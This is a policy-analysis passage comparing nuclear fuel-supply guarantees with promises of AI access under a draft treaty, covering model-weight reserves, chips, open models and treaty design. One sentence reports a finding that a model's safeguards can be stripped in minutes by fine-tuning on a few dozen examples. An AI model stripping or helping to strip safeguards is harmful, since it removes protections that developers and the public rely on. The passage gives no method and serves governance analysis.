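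### Which step would fail?

The IAEA bank stores uranium hexafluoride, but a reactor needs finished fuel assemblies. A reserve of model weights could leave a similar gap, because a country also needs chips, electricity and skilled staff to run a large model, and its people need internet access to use it. Dennis and colleagues note that any one of these resources may be of little use without the others, and that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips used for AI.

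Chips may be the hardest part to replace. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country could hold a legal copy of an excellent model and still be unable to serve it to many users. The draft treaty would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility, so any large service would depend on a facility that inspectors watched.

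### Who would have to deliver first?

Fuel buyers had to accept the American conditions of 1978 but never got the promised fuel authority. Under the 2009 swap, Iran would have given up its uranium about a year before receiving its reactor fuel. Smaller members of an AI treaty could face the same problem. They would put their chips under monitoring and stop certain research, then wait for the infrastructure they had joined to get. Scher and colleagues also propose a staged version that begins with transparency measures, so the sacrifices would at least come gradually.

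Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them could end up more vulnerable than before. They recommend that leading states start immediately with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for health care and agriculture. Recipients would then get some of the benefits up front. A country keeps its cables and power lines even if relations with the donor sour, so a wary recipient may value them more than a larger promise. But they would not compensate it for giving up its own frontier research.

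A state that gave up AI development might be able to resume it sooner than a state that gave up enrichment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years, it would be about one twenty-seventh of the original amount. But the country would only reach the level that others had reached three years earlier, and it would still need chips.

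### How access to a model differs from fuel

| | Reactor fuel | Remote access to a model | Weights stored at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a cutoff | The loaded core keeps running, for up to about 18 months | Service can stop at once | The model keeps working |
| Building a reserve | Possible for several years' use | Not possible | One copy is enough, with chips to run it |
| Effect of use | Consumes the fuel | Consumes nothing the user owns | Leaves the weights unchanged |
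| Effect of time | Stored fuel still fits its reactor | The supplier decides when to update | The model falls behind newer ones |
| Copying | Impossible | The user receives answers, not weights | Easy |
| Supplier's control after delivery | Inspections and consent rights | Almost complete | Very little |

A state that relies on remote access to AI is in a weaker position than any nuclear buyer, which can run its reactor on the fuel already loaded while it negotiates. A ministry that runs its tax system on a foreign company's model could lose access in an afternoon. The supplier could also limit use or withhold newer versions without cutting off access entirely.

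Stored model weights give better protection than stored fuel in one respect, because running a model does not consume its weights. However, a stored model becomes outdated as newer ones are developed. It might process tax returns well for years but be a poor defence against hackers using newer models. A treaty that actually halted AI progress would ease this problem, because the stored model would not fall as far behind.

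Countries can also turn to openly released AI models, which have no equivalent in uranium supply. Gomes argues that these models are one of the main ways for poorer countries to get AI capacity, because others have already paid for the training and smaller versions run on ordinary servers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company under American export restrictions, openly released its R1 model in January 2025 and claimed it rivalled leading private systems. Dennis and colleagues judged that month that the best open models were relatively close to the best closed ones. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A country that lost an American AI service could therefore probably replace much of it, if it had the chips to run an open model.

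This second source is not guaranteed either. Nobody can take back downloaded weights, but a developer can decide not to publish its next model. The draft treaty's limit on training would also prevent new open models as large as R1.

### Do the differences make the comparison useless?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the main objections to doing so. Critics such as Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero stress that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Stewart adds that AI is digital and hard to detect. Other objections are that private organisations do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and unpredictable.

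Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology aren't closely similar, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right for supply promises. Some of the objections also have less force here than they do against an "IAEA for AI", because the relevant comparison is with reactor fuel, a civilian product that private companies sell.

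Two differences between nuclear fuel and AI still matter a great deal. First, a fuel guarantee can specify a number of tonnes at 4.95% enrichment, but "access to advanced AI" has no such measure, and any model named in a treaty would soon be out of date. Second, secret AI development is hard to detect, and a supplier that cannot tell whether a recipient is doing it will want to keep the power to cut that recipient off. Belfield answers that frontier training needs huge data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors can find, but accepts that his plans would make much less sense if better algorithms or training spread across many sites removed that need.

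In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, think the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think rivals would see an AI plan that locked in one country's lead the same way.

### What a credible promise would need

The requirements below are inferences from the nuclear cases and the properties of AI models. Nobody has tested them.

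| Failure | What a promise of access would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A later law overrides the promise | Chips or weights already in the recipient's hands, or weights in escrow with a third party that releases them automatically | Chips wear out, and the third party's government may interfere |
| The rules exclude the states most afraid | Published criteria, a judge that suppliers do not control, and some basic access for states that fail | Suppliers refuse to help a government they consider dangerous |
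| The reserve misses the step that fails | A guarantee of a working service, including chips and power, perhaps through shared computing centres | The host country takes over the centre |
| The recipient gives up its side first | Limits that start when the benefits arrive and lapse if they stop | Many states resume dangerous work at once |
| The stored model falls behind | A schedule for newer models, with an agreed test of their ability | The parties disagree about the test, or the supplier considers the next model too dangerous to share |

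The strongest of these assurances is a copy of the weights, which suppliers also have the most reason to refuse. Gomes cites findings by the UK's AI Security Institute that a user can strip a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Nobody can recall a powerful model once many people hold it. Suppliers will probably prefer to offer remote access, which is the easiest kind of access to cut off.

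A country that only wants to use AI could protect itself fairly cheaply by buying from several companies and keeping an open model and some chips in reserve, much as cautious utilities have done with fuel. These measures would not satisfy a government that wants to develop AI itself. Dennis and colleagues identify technological self-determination as a separate motive for sharing AI, and note that a deal forbidding a country to build competing models could undermine that self-determination. Brazil made a similar complaint about nuclear technology in the 1970s.
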